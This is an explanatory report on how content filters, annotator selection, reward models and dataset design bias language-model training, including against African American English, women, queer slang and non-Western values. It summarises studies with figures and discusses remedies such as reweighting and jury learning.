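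The list also can't be the main reason that the dialect is so rare in C4. Only 0.07% of the final documents were in African American English, but by the same figures the share was only about 0.11% before the list was applied. Another filter may have contributed, since C4 kept only pages that a program rated at least 99% likely to be English. Ghimire cites earlier work showing that such programs often misidentify the dialect.

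### Labels that penalise a dialect

In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) studied two collections of labelled tweets that researchers often used to train classifiers. In both, tweets in African American English were more likely to have a label such as "offensive" or "abusive". A classifier trained on one collection flagged 46% of the harmless tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9% of those in White-aligned English.

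The other classifier also made the opposite mistake of treating harmful tweets as ordinary. It did so for 30.5% of the White-aligned tweets that annotators had labelled hateful, abusive or spam, but for only 4.2% of such tweets in African American English. A filter built on it would delete harmless text in African American English while keeping more of the harmful text in White-aligned English. If annotators had wrongly called some harmless tweets offensive, the true false-alarm rates were even higher.

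The researchers then tested whether more information would change the labels. Without it, annotators said that 42.5% of the tweets in African American English could offend somebody. When the instructions named the likely dialect, the figure fell to 33.1%, and when they asked annotators to consider the author's likely race, it fell to 30.1%. Some annotators may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced, so the experiment doesn't prove that they understood the tweets better. (How much labels vary with the annotator's own background is a separate question.)

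Raising the threshold would not remove this gap. Ghimire used an older classifier to score 10,000 tweets in each dialect. The average toxicity score was 0.28 for African American English and 0.15 for standard English, and the classifier flagged more African American English tweets at nearly every threshold. The comparison covers only that classifier and assumes that all the tweets were harmless.

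Xu and colleagues measured how such labels affect a language model by testing four methods of making GPT-2 less toxic, all of which relied on a dataset of labelled comments. One method raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by a factor of 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English but 4.3 on tweets that mentioned minorities. Another method had an adjustable strength. Perplexity on African American English was about three times as high as on White-aligned English in the original model, and almost 400 times as high when this method was at its strongest setting. Human judges also found that the treated models were more likely to change the subject when the prompt was in African American English.

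These methods altered a finished model or its output, so they provide only indirect evidence about filtering before training. One of them, further training on comments labelled non-toxic, is fairly similar to such filtering.

### Fewer women in the pictures

The clearest causal evidence comes from images, because OpenAI trained one model on filtered data and another on the same data without the filter. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how the company filtered violent and sexual images out of the training data for its image generator. When asked for "a ceo", the model trained on unfiltered data mostly drew men, while the one trained on filtered data drew men almost exclusively.

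The filters reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in the image captions by 14% and of "man" by 6%. OpenAI suspected that the classifier might be biased, but also that the original data showed women in sexual contexts more often than men. If the data was skewed this way, even a filter that made no mistakes would remove more images of women than of men.

OpenAI corrected the balance by giving some of the remaining images more weight. It trained another classifier to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered collection, and then set:

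weight = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

Suppose a collection is half dogs and half cats, and a filter removes 75% of the dogs and 50% of the cats. Dogs are then a third of what remains. An ideal classifier would give dogs a weight of 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 and cats a weight of 0.75, so each dog would count twice as much as each cat, which restores the even split. OpenAI deliberately kept its classifier simple so that it would learn broad categories rather than the filter's exact rule. Weighting reduced the changes in the frequency of "woman" and "man" to about 1% each.

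For the next version, OpenAI also relaxed its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for categories such as graphic sexual content, according to its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023). This enlarged the training set and reduced the bias against generating women.

### What filters remove from recent web pages

Stranisci and Hardmeier applied seven filters to samples from an August 2024 crawl and counted how many mentions of named people each removed. They sorted the people by gender and by whether their origins were Western or "post-colonial", a category that includes African Americans and other minorities in Western countries.

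| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 word list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase slur list | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Perspective API | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| fastText toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |
| Quality filter (resembles Wikipedia) | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
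| Quality filter (resembles pages shared on Reddit) | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

All five harm filters removed mentions of women at a higher rate than mentions of men, although the difference is tiny for Perspective, a toxicity-scoring tool from Alphabet's Jigsaw unit. Part of the difference comes from pornography. Pornographic actor was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the filters removed, and a developer may want to remove many of those pages. The counts cover only people well known enough to have an entry in Wikidata, a public database, and don't record who wrote the pages.

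The filters often flagged different sentences as harmful. Profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that the fastText classifier flagged. The quality filters removed far more text than the other filters, but could not replace a harm filter. The one based on Wikipedia kept about 85% of all sentences and more than 90% of those that the harm filters had flagged.

In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (June 2026), Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues extended this work to guardrails, which are models that check prompts and answers while a chatbot is in use. They looked for "epistemic erasure", in which mentions of marginalised groups disappear first from the training data and then from the model's answers. They tested four filters and three guardrails on sentences from about 103,000 web documents. The table shows how often five of these systems flagged sentences that mentioned various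 groups.

| Group mentioned | C4 word list | Dolma toxicity classifier | Llama Guard | MD-Judge | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisgender people | 48.5% | 23.0% | 21.5% | 33.0% | 43.6% |
| Transgender people | 76.8% | 20.5% | 38.1% | 48.1% | 68.3% |
| Men | 47.3% | 23.5% | 19.4% | 31.3% | 42.1% |
| Women | 61.4% | 25.5% | 30.1% | 43.3% | 56.5% |
| Western Europe | 46.4% | 29.0% | 6.5% | 26.9% | 37.9% |
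| Central America | 99.3% | 8.1% | 95.9% | 65.9% | 98.7% |

The percentages are high because the comparison includes only sentences that at least one of the four filters flagged. The word list's 76.8% for transgender people is therefore a share of those flagged sentences, not of all sentences about transgender people. The figures show which filters flagged these sentences, but they can't establish how much more often a group loses text overall. The rates for Central America are so close to 100% that they may reflect a batch of similar pages, such as sexual advertisements.

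Two linguistics students also read 500 of the sentences and decided whether they would remove each one, weighing the harm of keeping it against the harm of losing it. They would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged and 91.3% of those the guardrails flagged. However, the researchers had deliberately chosen many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so the error rate on ordinary flagged text could be much lower.

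### One sentence and three filters

In African American English, "I saw his ass yesterday" can simply mean "I saw him yesterday". The word "ass" is among the C4 list's most frequent matches, so filtering with the list would delete the whole page containing that sentence.

A toxicity classifier can consider the words around an offensive term, but this doesn't help much with sentences like "I saw his ass yesterday." Sap and colleagues found that Perspective gave that sentence a toxicity score of 95% and gave "I saw him yesterday" a score of 6%. Any ordinary threshold would remove the first and keep the second, although they report the same event.

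A language model that reads the whole page could do better. If the writer goes on to describe a pleasant lunch with a cousin, that context is a good reason to keep the page. But a short forum post may lack such context, and a model that handles the dialect poorly may misclassify even a clear case. In the 2026 audit, Qwen3Guard labelled a plain description of how doctors examine warts "controversial", under the heading of unethical acts.

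Reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves with pride or affection, are a harder test. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight language models and moderation systems on 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs and labelled by members of the relevant community. None of the systems reliably agreed with the community labels, and all did worst on language reclaimed by Black communities. Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt changed the models' explanations more than their decisions. The systems included older models such as GPT-4o, so newer ones may do better.

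### Remedies

Giving annotators better context is probably the easiest improvement, since Sap and colleagues reduced the share of tweets labelled offensive just by changing the instructions. Giving a filter the same information is harder because most web pages don't state who wrote them. Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026), in *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, had a language model estimate from tweets and user profiles whether each author was LGBTQ+, then used these estimates to help detect reclaimed slurs. Their system performed about as well as an ordinary classifier without the estimates. Guessing people's sexuality in order to filter their writing also raises a privacy problem.

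Before using a filter, developers can check its errors separately for each group. Stranisci and Hardmeier single out the Dolma corpus as a rare case in which the builders tested their toxicity classifier on several English dialects. Such checks reveal errors without fixing them, and they require harmless text from each group, labeled by people who understand it.

Reweighting can restore a group's share of the data. After filtering with the C4 word list, each surviving document in African American English would need to count about 1.6 times as much as one in White-aligned English (0.938 / 0.58). But the surviving documents contain no listed words, so the model would train on the right proportion of the dialect only in a censored form. Rewriting pages, as Maini and colleagues did, has a similar weakness. A model could keep a sentence's information but remove its dialect, for example by changing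 "I saw his ass yesterday" to "I saw him yesterday".

Developers could instead add harmless text from the affected groups. For *SLAyiNG*, Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues (2025) collected 3,405 harmless examples of queer slang from subtitles, Reddit and podcasts. Training a small model on these examples reduced its measured bias against queer people. The team also compared models trained on different data, and those with less measured bias tended to be worse at predicting queer slang. A developer who tested only for bias could therefore miss that a filter had made a model worse at understanding how a group writes.

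### When is over-removal worth it?

OpenAI deliberately accepted many false positives when it filtered the training data for DALL·E 2. The filters removed about 5% of the images, and most of these broke no rule. The company reasoned that it could teach a model something new later, but that making it forget something it had learned would be much harder.

This argument is strong when the material is dangerous enough, like the text on biological weapons that O'Brien and colleagues filtered out. Missing a few such documents could matter a great deal, and the filter wrongly removes mainly scientific text rather than text written the way a particular group of people speaks.

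The argument is much weaker for offensive language. Removing abusive text does not reliably prevent abusive behaviour, so the extra deletions improve safety less. The damage is also harder to repair than OpenAI's reasoning implies, because somebody first has to notice which writing is missing. A general benchmark is unlikely to reveal the gap, since a dialect that makes up 0.07% of a corpus will have little effect on an average score.

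## How much do the labels depend on who the annotators are?

Suppose 100 annotators judge one comment. Seventy come from a group in which 20% of people call it harmful, and 30 from a group in which 80% do. The comment gets 14 votes for "harmful" from the first group and 24 from the second, or 38 in total, so a majority vote labels it harmless. With the group sizes reversed, 62 of the 100 call the same comment harmful, although nobody has changed their mind. If s is the second group's share of the annotators, then:

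share who call it harmful = 0.2 × (1 − s) + 0.8 × s

The label changes when s passes one half. Chance also affects the label, because most datasets have only three to five annotators per item. Three people drawn at random from the original 100 would label the comment harmful 32% of the time, and five would do so 28% of the time.

### Hiring

Two papers describe in detail how companies hired people to compare a model's answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) covers InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) covers an early Anthropic assistant.

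| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Source | About 40 contractors from Upwork (a freelance marketplace) and Scale AI (a data-labelling company) | US workers on Mechanical Turk with its "Masters" qualification, and some from Upwork |
| Screening | Agreement with the researchers, sample answers, and self-assessed ability to spot sensitive speech | Sophistication and variety of their writing |
| Instructions | Detailed, with helpfulness first during training | Mostly the annotators' own intuitions |
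| Agreement | 73% with each other | 63% with the researchers |
| Who answered a survey | 19 people: 53% Southeast Asian, 32% White | 115 general workers: 82% White, 9% Black |

Both companies described the result as human preferences, but they asked quite different humans.

OpenAI looked for candidates who agreed with its researchers about 75% of the time, both on which texts were sensitive and on which answers were better. A candidate who agreed only 67% of the time would probably not get the job, whether their judgement was poor or just different. OpenAI did want people who could recognise offence to many groups. It could not legally hire by demographic group, so it asked candidates which topics and cultures they felt able to judge. The screening didn't make the annotators unusually alike. A second team, which evaluated the model and was hired without the test, agreed with each other slightly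 more often (77%) than the screened team did.

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic looked at the roughly 20 annotators who had produced about 80% of the data, and kept those whose conversations were sophisticated and varied. They decided against screening by agreement, partly because annotators who raised difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores. Their approach avoids penalising dissent but favours fluent writers. They also tried workers from other countries and thought their work was considerably worse, but they relied on spot checks rather than a systematic comparison. A researcher who judges people by their writing could mistake unfamiliar English for poor judgement. The preference for fluent writers seems to be common, since *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) says annotators are supposed to be well educated and have excellent English.

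The 63% agreement between Anthropic's annotators and researchers is low for a choice between two answers. If both groups picked each position equally often, they would agree 50% of the time by chance, and Cohen's kappa would be about 0.26.

Labels also depend on the instructions annotators receive. OpenAI told annotators to put helpfulness first when they labelled training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The same person could therefore prefer a useful but risky answer in one task and reject it in the other. Anthropic told its annotators that "lying isn't helpful", yet they often preferred answers containing web addresses that didn't work.

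Ouyang and colleagues list themselves, along with the annotators, among the people whose preferences they captured, because they wrote the instructions and settled difficult cases in a shared chat room. They also list OpenAI's customers, who supplied most of the prompts. OpenAI had picked those customers from a waitlist that began with its own employees.

*A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024) gives dataset builders a standard field for recording annotators' demographics. But the field is useful only if a company fills it in and publishes the result. It also doesn't cover the people who write governing documents such as Claude's constitution. Their judgement matters more as models take over the ranking of answers.

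### Beliefs and backgrounds

After the 2019 study of dialect and toxicity labels, some of the same researchers studied the annotators. For *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues had 641 people in the United States rate 15 posts. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people, five were in African American English, and five contained swearing but attacked nobody. The annotators then answered questions about their identity and beliefs.

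The table shows how these traits related to the annotators' average rating of how offensive the prejudiced posts were. The correlation r runs from −1 to 1, and d is the gap between two groups' averages in standard deviations. The last column converts each r or d to a rough share of the variation between annotators. These shares overlap, so they should not be added together.

| Trait | Association with rating the posts offensive | Share of variation |
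|---|---|---|
| Endorses racist beliefs | r = −0.51 | 26% |
| Thinks hate speech is harmful | r = 0.45 | 20% |
| Values the freedom to offend | r = −0.39 | 16% |
| Politically conservative | r = −0.37 | 14% |
| Woman rather than man | d = 0.32 | 2% |
| Black rather than White | d = 0.30 | 1% |

Annotators' beliefs mattered far more than their race. On a five-point scale, Black annotators rated these posts 3.85 on average and White annotators rated them 3.59. In the example of the 100 annotators, group membership would account for about a third of the variation in votes. Real demographic groups overlap much more than the groups in that example. A developer who balanced annotators by race alone could still have a team whose beliefs lean heavily one way.

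Part of the strongest correlation is to be expected. The scale for racist beliefs measures denial of racial inequality, and one of the posts claimed that racism against Black people "isn't that big of a deal". Anyone who agrees with that post will probably not find it offensive. The correlation is still just as relevant to a developer who has to rely on the labels.

Unexpectedly, Black and White annotators did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the posts in African American English. In a second study, 173 annotators rated 571 posts, some of which also contained slurs or swearing. Two White conservatives, two White liberals and two Black people rated each post. Conservatives rated the posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist than liberals did.

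Sap and colleagues also compared these ratings with Perspective's toxicity scores. For the prejudiced posts, the toxicity scores had a correlation of 0.29 with the racism ratings of annotators who scored high on racist beliefs, and 0.17 with the ratings of those who scored low. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056), and the researchers call this part of their work a pilot study.

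For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected enough labels to study disagreement about a chatbot's safety. In one part of the dataset, every annotator judged the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke unsafe answers. The researchers aimed for equal numbers in 12 groups defined by age and race. They recruited 123 people in the United States, then dropped 19 for low-quality work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Most of these exclusions were probably right, but dropping people who gave every conversation the same label could also remove someone with unusually strict or relaxed standards.

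The remaining 104 people included 21 Asian, 23 Black, 22 Latine, 25 White and 13 multiracial annotators. Latine annotators agreed with each other most by one measure, but White annotators agreed most and multiracial annotators least by two others, so it is hard to say which group agrees most about safety. The groups are also small, so one person can change the percentage of a group that gives a conversation a particular label by four to eight points.

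Recruiting equal numbers of annotators from each group is a deliberate choice, but other choices are also reasonable. It makes small groups easier to study, while a sample that matches the census represents each group in proportion to its share of the population. In the opening example, a sample that matched a population split 70 to 30 would label the comment harmless, while equal groups would produce a tie.

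*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk et al., 2024) includes ratings from 1,500 English-speaking participants in 75 countries, with census-matched samples for the United States and the United Kingdom. The researchers gave participants no guidelines on what makes a good answer. They linked each rating to a detailed profile of the person who gave it, so other researchers can rerun a comparison between models with a different mix of people.

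The mix of annotators can change which model wins. Suppose 60% of one group and 30% of another prefer model A to model B. Model A wins with 51% of the votes if the first group makes up 70% of the sample, but loses with 45% if the groups are the same size. Readers can't see this effect in a leaderboard that reports only the overall winner.

### Pay, abusive text and who stays

How annotators are paid affects whose judgements make up most of a dataset. Anthropic paid its Mechanical Turk workers by the task and its Upwork workers by the hour. The two groups had about the same number of regular annotators, but the Mechanical Turk workers produced 80 to 85% of the comparisons in a typical week. They chose to do more tasks, and being paid by the task encouraged them to keep conversations shorter. Anthropic tried to keep everyone's pay well above California's minimum wage, and raised the rate per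 task when annotators reported that a slower model made their tasks take longer.

At OpenAI, 17 of the 19 annotators who answered a satisfaction survey said the pay was fair. But about half of the annotators didn't answer, and unhappy ones may have been less likely to respond to a survey from the people they worked for.

The work can also be distressing. For its harmlessness data, Anthropic asked people to provoke offensive and harmful answers and then choose the worse of two. Sap and colleagues warn that moderating content can cause significant psychological harm. That harm is reason enough to limit annotators' exposure and support them, but the distress may also change the labels. If the people most upset by abuse leave first, those who remain will tend to find less of it harmful, and they may also get used to it.

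Neither effect would necessarily show up as disagreement, because the remaining annotators could agree more than the original team did. Developers could check for both effects by having new and experienced annotators label the same items. Anthropic's pool of annotators changed during its project, and Bai and colleagues think the quality of the annotators' work probably improved. They also suspect that experienced annotators had more unusual conversations, because annotators had been told not to repeat themselves.

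### Annotators also choose the questions

Anthropic's annotators wrote the users' side of each conversation, so they chose the topics as well as the preferred answers. *Value Imprint* (Obi, Pant and colleagues, 2024) audited the resulting dataset. Five researchers sorted 6,501 items from the dataset into seven categories of value. They agreed closely on a trial set of 200 items (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.85).

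| Value | Share of items |
|---|---|
| Information seeking | 37.0% |
| Wisdom and knowledge | 30.8% |
| Duty and accountability | 9.5% |
| Civility and tolerance | 7.6% |
| Empathy and helpfulness | 6.1% |
| Well-being and peace | 5.9% |
| Justice, human and animal rights | 3.1% |

A classifier trained on these labels found even less about justice and rights in the full dataset (1.8%). It found almost nothing in two other datasets, one of questions answered using web search (0.04%) and one of answers written by GPT-4 (0.17%). Obi and colleagues worry that models trained on such data will do badly in situations that call for civic values.

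However, the categories mostly describe topics. A question about where to get a flu vaccination counts as information seeking, and one about which branch of the military is largest counts as wisdom and knowledge. The full dataset pairs each chosen answer with a rejected one, and the mix of values was nearly identical in both groups. Wisdom and knowledge accounted for 33.8% of the chosen conversations and 33.7% of the rejected ones, and justice and rights for 1.8% of each. A reward model learns from the difference between the two answers, so it does not learn to prefer a value that is equally common in both groups.

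The audit does show where a reward model has few examples to learn from. But 1.8% of the dataset is still about 3,000 pairs, and Solaiman and Dennison changed GPT-3's answers with only 80 texts, so the quality of those pairs may matter more than their number. Obi and colleagues found some chosen answers that nobody should want a model to imitate, including one that went along with a request for ways to make society worse for women.

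### Alternatives to a single label

The simplest remedy is to keep the vote counts in the dataset. If 38 of 100 annotators called a comment harmful, a developer filtering text could then decide whether 38% is enough to remove it.

For preference data, keeping the spread is not sufficient. Reward models usually learn scores that fit this formula:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

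If 62% of people prefer answer A to answer B, the reward model should score A about 0.49 higher. The size of that gap reflects the disagreement, but reinforcement learning then pushes the assistant towards the answer with the higher score, so the 38% who preferred B will mostly get A.

Another option is to model each annotator. In 2022, Davani and colleagues built a classifier that processes a text once and then produces a separate prediction for every annotator. It can represent one annotator who disagrees with all the others, but it can't predict how someone who didn't label the training data would label a text.

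Gordon and colleagues proposed jury learning in the same year. Their system also predicts individual annotators' labels, but the developer specifies a jury, for instance 12 people with a set number from each group, and the system predicts how that jury would vote. For the comment in the opening example, a jury with eight members from the first group and four from the second would cast about five votes for "harmful". With those numbers reversed, it would cast about seven. The developer still chooses whose views count, but has to state the choice openly.

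Parappan and Henao (2026), in *Labels have Human Values*, group judgements instead of people. One person's judgements can therefore belong to different groups, such as one made out of concern for safety and another out of respect for autonomy. Their method can form groups from the reasons annotators give, from an established list of values, or, less directly, from demographics. It learns a list of numbers for each group and adds it to the numbers that represent the text, so its prediction for the same text can differ between groups.

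The method also trains the model to be calibrated within every group. If the model gives a set of conversations a 70% chance of being called unsafe by members of a group, those members should call them unsafe about 70% of the time. In the table, the groups are demographic, and the results are for the larger part of DICES, which has 990 conversations and annotators from India and the United States.

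| Method | Prediction score (chance is 0.5) | Calibration slope (ideal is 1) | Closeness to minority labels (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label only | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Separate prediction for each annotator | 0.70 | 1.11 | 0.63 |
| Value-calibrated | 0.76 | 1.02 | 0.68 |

The comparison somewhat favours the new method because it is the only one of the three that uses information about which groups each annotator belongs to. The gain was smaller on Anthropic's preference data, where the new method identified the preferred answer 64% of the time, compared with 61% for the majority-label method.

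Parappan and Henao used ValuePrism to test the version that groups people's reasons. GPT-4 wrote the reasons in ValuePrism, so the test doesn't show that the method can separate the outlooks of real annotators. To predict a label, they also chose the group using the reason given for that same label, which may partly reveal the label.

A developer who can predict disagreement better still has to decide what to do about it. A chatbot can sometimes adapt its answer to the user, but a pretraining filter either keeps a page or removes it for everyone.

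### What the reward model already prefers

Annotators would not fully determine a reward model's scores, however well they were chosen. Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, and it keeps some of that model's biases.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested ten reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. Each model scored every token in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The researchers compared the ranks of words about agency, such as "success", with those of words about communion, such as "love" and "friends". Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The differences were moderate (d between 0.40 and 0.43).

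These preferences are relative, and communion words were also more common than agency words among the Llama models' top ten answers. But an earlier study of two reward models from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, found that the Gemma-based model scored versions of "Love" highest, while the Llama-based one scored versions of "Freedom" highest.

To trace the difference to its source, Christian and colleagues compared the language models themselves. For each possible answer, let p be its probability in Gemma and q its probability in Llama:

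score = ½(p + q) × (log q − log p)

A high score means that Llama is more likely than Gemma to use the word. The first factor keeps words that neither model would use from dominating the result. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters. The original pretrained versions of one small model from each family showed the same split between agency and communion, so the difference did not begin with post-training.

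The researchers then trained their own reward models on identical preference data. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the Llama and Gemma versions narrowed over the first third of training but never closed. With another dataset, roughly 100,000 comparisons largely removed the gap, though models based on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both after that much training. A pair of reward models from another team kept a large gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, perhaps because their training method was designed to preserve more of the original model.

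These tests used one-word answers, which are very different from advice about a real decision. More preference data usually brought the reward models closer together, so the results don't show that annotators have no effect. The original model probably still has much influence on whether a reward model favors freedom over love because few of the comparisons bear on that question. Recruiting a more diverse team of annotators would not change this unless they also compared answers that raise the question.

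## Can one dataset represent the values of many cultures?

Recruiting annotators from many countries isn't enough to make a dataset represent their cultures, because its text, questions and categories can all favour one culture before any annotator sees them. For example, annotators from ten countries can't express a religious outlook if they must choose between two secular answers.

### How one culture comes to dominate

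The languages in a corpus affect whose lives it describes, but they are only a rough guide to this. In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label cultural text in CulturaX, a multilingual web corpus, by the place it describes. Of the cultural text in Portuguese, 74% was about Brazil and 11% about Portugal. The United States, Spain and France came next, ahead of Angola and Mozambique, where millions of people speak Portuguese.

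Translating English items into other languages adds even less, because a translated question about tipping in an American restaurant is still about America. Translation can also change how a model responds. Pistilli, Leidinger and colleagues (2024) built a test called *CIVICS* from 699 statements on subjects such as immigration and surrogacy, which they collected by hand from governments, campaign groups and news agencies in five languages. Five chatbots refused to respond to the German statements 29 times in the original and 77 times in English translation.

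The categories used to label data can also reflect a particular culture. Much AI ethics treats autonomy as individuals making their own choices. *Decolonial AI as Disenclosure* (2024) discusses an alternative based on Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which people are who they are through their relationships. Suppose a woman asks whether to take a job abroad against her parents' wishes. An annotator scoring answers for "respect for autonomy" may mark down one that suggests settling the matter with her family, although the Ubuntu view could count that as autonomy. CIVICS has a similar limitation, since five White researchers in the US, the UK and the EU labeled it using values taken from human rights documents.

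National averages hide the values of minorities. Yao, Hwang and colleagues surveyed people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore for *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026). On one measure, the average difference in values between cultures was 0.354, but the difference between demographic groups within a culture was nearly as large, at 0.306.

### How much cultural text reaches each stage

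Sahu and colleagues labelled 5.6 million examples from widely used datasets to measure how much cultural content each training stage contains. The table shows four of these datasets. Dolci, the one with example answers, was part of Olmo 3's post-training.

| Stage | Cultural, all subjects | Cultural, humanities and arts only | Share of examples that are mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining (CulturaX) | 65% | 88% | 0.1% |
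| Example answers (Dolci) | 12% | 49% | 42% |
| Preference data (UltraFeedback) | 18% | 36% | 4% |
| Reasoning (OpenThoughts) | 0.8% | 26% | 89% |

Sahu and colleagues describe a steady decline in the share of cultural content, although that share is higher in the preference data than in the example answers. Mathematics explains much of the decline, but the share also falls within the humanities.

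The method probably explains part of the drop. The researchers labelled whole documents from the pretraining corpus but only the users' prompts from the later datasets, and a short prompt is less likely to mention a festival or a town. They also took equal numbers of documents from most languages, so the 65% figure doesn't apply to an ordinary English-heavy corpus. People often disagreed about which texts were cultural (Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.24 to 0.57 depending on the language). Most of the cultural text was factual or only mentioned things like food and holidays, so the findings are more about cultural knowledge than values.

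Still, a developer who wants to keep cultural content has to do more than add languages, which increased the number of places a dataset covered but not its share of cultural content. Training a finished model further on only the cultural examples raised its score on an etiquette test by only 0.2 points and lowered its mathematics score by 5 points. Keeping all the examples and labeling them by culture, place, subject and task raised the etiquette score by 8 points and a score for avoiding stereotypes by 6, but lowered the score on a test of everyday cultural knowledge by a point.

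### Offering annotators a real choice

Preference data is also limited by the answers a model gives annotators to choose from. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) measured this limit with 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For most requests, people chose among four answers: two that leaned towards opposite values, a balanced one, and an ordinary answer from Meta's Llama. The values came from two scales that summarise much of the variation in the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious to secular, and the other from concern for economic and physical security to self-expression.

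In every country, people's choices were spread widely around the middle of both scales. But when 21 language models answered the same requests in English, nearly all their answers were on the secular and self-expressive side. Only 41% of people had preferences within the range the models covered. The models leaned less that way in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some gave more traditional answers in Hindi.

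Developers usually generate each candidate answer independently. If a model gives a traditional answer with probability p, the chance that a set of four includes at least one is:

1 − (1 − p)⁴

On average, only 15% of sets of four answers included a traditional one, which corresponds to about a 4% chance that any single answer is traditional. At that rate, an annotator would have to read about 23 answers to have a 60% chance of seeing a traditional one. When Zhang and colleagues asked one model to write all four answers together and make them "represent diverse values", 60% of sets included a traditional answer.

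They then tested whether models could learn a given outlook from each kind of set. Models trained on independent answers stayed close to their default behaviour. Those trained on deliberately varied answers expressed the intended value better than the original models in about 70 to 90% of comparisons. GPT-4o both picked the preferred answers and judged the results, so although the experiment shows that varied answers make a preference learnable, it doesn't show that the models learned what real annotators wanted.

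The researchers used this method to build the Community Alignment dataset, which contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators from the same five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are not in English. Unlike PRISM, the dataset has many prompts (2,582) that at least ten people judged, so users can see how opinions on one question differ. However, it covers few countries, and annotators may choose an answer for reasons unrelated to values.

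### Turning a survey into preference data

In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) made training data from the Integrated Values Survey, in which social scientists asked 156,658 people in 92 countries about their values. They kept the questions about how people ought to live and dropped those about habits and facts, such as whether elections are fair. For each of 2,000 respondents from 20 countries, a language model turned the answers into everyday dilemmas, each with one reply that fits the person's values and another that does not. For example, the answers of someone who put family far above leisure might become a dilemma about whether to cancel a holiday to help a cousin move house.

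This produced about 500,000 pairs of replies, all in English. To check whether the replies preserved the respondents' values, the researchers trained a simple classifier to predict which of five countries a respondent came from. It was right 89% of the time using the survey answers and 78% using the generated replies, compared with 20% for random guessing.

They then trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1 for each of the five countries and tested it on 900 dilemmas from a different framework, GLOBE, which scores societies from 1 to 7 on nine cultural dimensions. A copy's error is its average distance from the country's own scores:

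error = (1/9) × sum over the nine dimensions of |model's score − country's score|

Training reduced the error by 15.7% for Japan and by 27.7% for India, with Brazil, Malaysia and Zimbabwe in between. Telling the original model the user's country reduced it by at most 6.3%. Even in the copy trained for India, 72% of the original error remained. GLOBE's scores come from middle managers, who may not share their compatriots' values.

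In India, Brazil and Japan, 176 people compared answers without knowing which model had written them, and picked the one more typical of values in their country. Of these, 104 compared copies trained on PLURAL with the original Llama. The estimated chance of choosing the trained copy was 72% in India, 71% in Japan and 58% in Brazil, where the difference could be due to chance. The other 72 compared the PLURAL copies with models trained on Community Alignment. Participants in India favored the PLURAL copies (62%), but those in Brazil were about evenly split (52%). The researchers used only the 36 dilemmas on which the models' scores differed most, so the advantage on ordinary questions is probably smaller.

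The copies for different countries also kept only about 18% of the variation between the countries themselves, so some of the improvement may come from a general move away from Llama's defaults that happened to suit all five.

### Do survey answers predict what people want?

PLURAL assumes that people's survey answers are a good guide to how an assistant should answer them. Surveys do describe people fairly well. In *AI and My Values* (2026), participants compared two charts of their values, one from a standard questionnaire and one that a language model had inferred from their chats. Without knowing which was which, 75% thought the questionnaire described them better. But one participant thought the model did best on the questions he had answered with "it depends".

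To test how much that matters, Yao and colleagues built a dataset called Re3Culture. They recruited more than 150 people from each of four cultures. They screened for long experience of the culture and sought a mix of ages, regions and ethnic groups. Participants filled in value questionnaires, then picked situations that they considered realistic, important and distinctive of their culture. For each situation, they ranked the values at stake, wrote a suitable answer and listed responses to avoid. The dataset has answers to more than 6,000 questions about such situations.

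A person's questionnaire answers predicted which of two values they would rank higher in a situation only about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Priorities changed with the subject. Participants gave conformity more weight than independence on questions about law and justice, but much less on questions about their own life choices. A language model translated the rankings into the questionnaire's categories, and any errors it made would make the questionnaire look less useful than it is. Even so, the result is a serious problem for anyone who wants to infer specific advice from general survey answers. PLURAL's results on GLOBE are compatible with it, because a survey can describe a country's general leanings without revealing much about what one person wants in a particular case.

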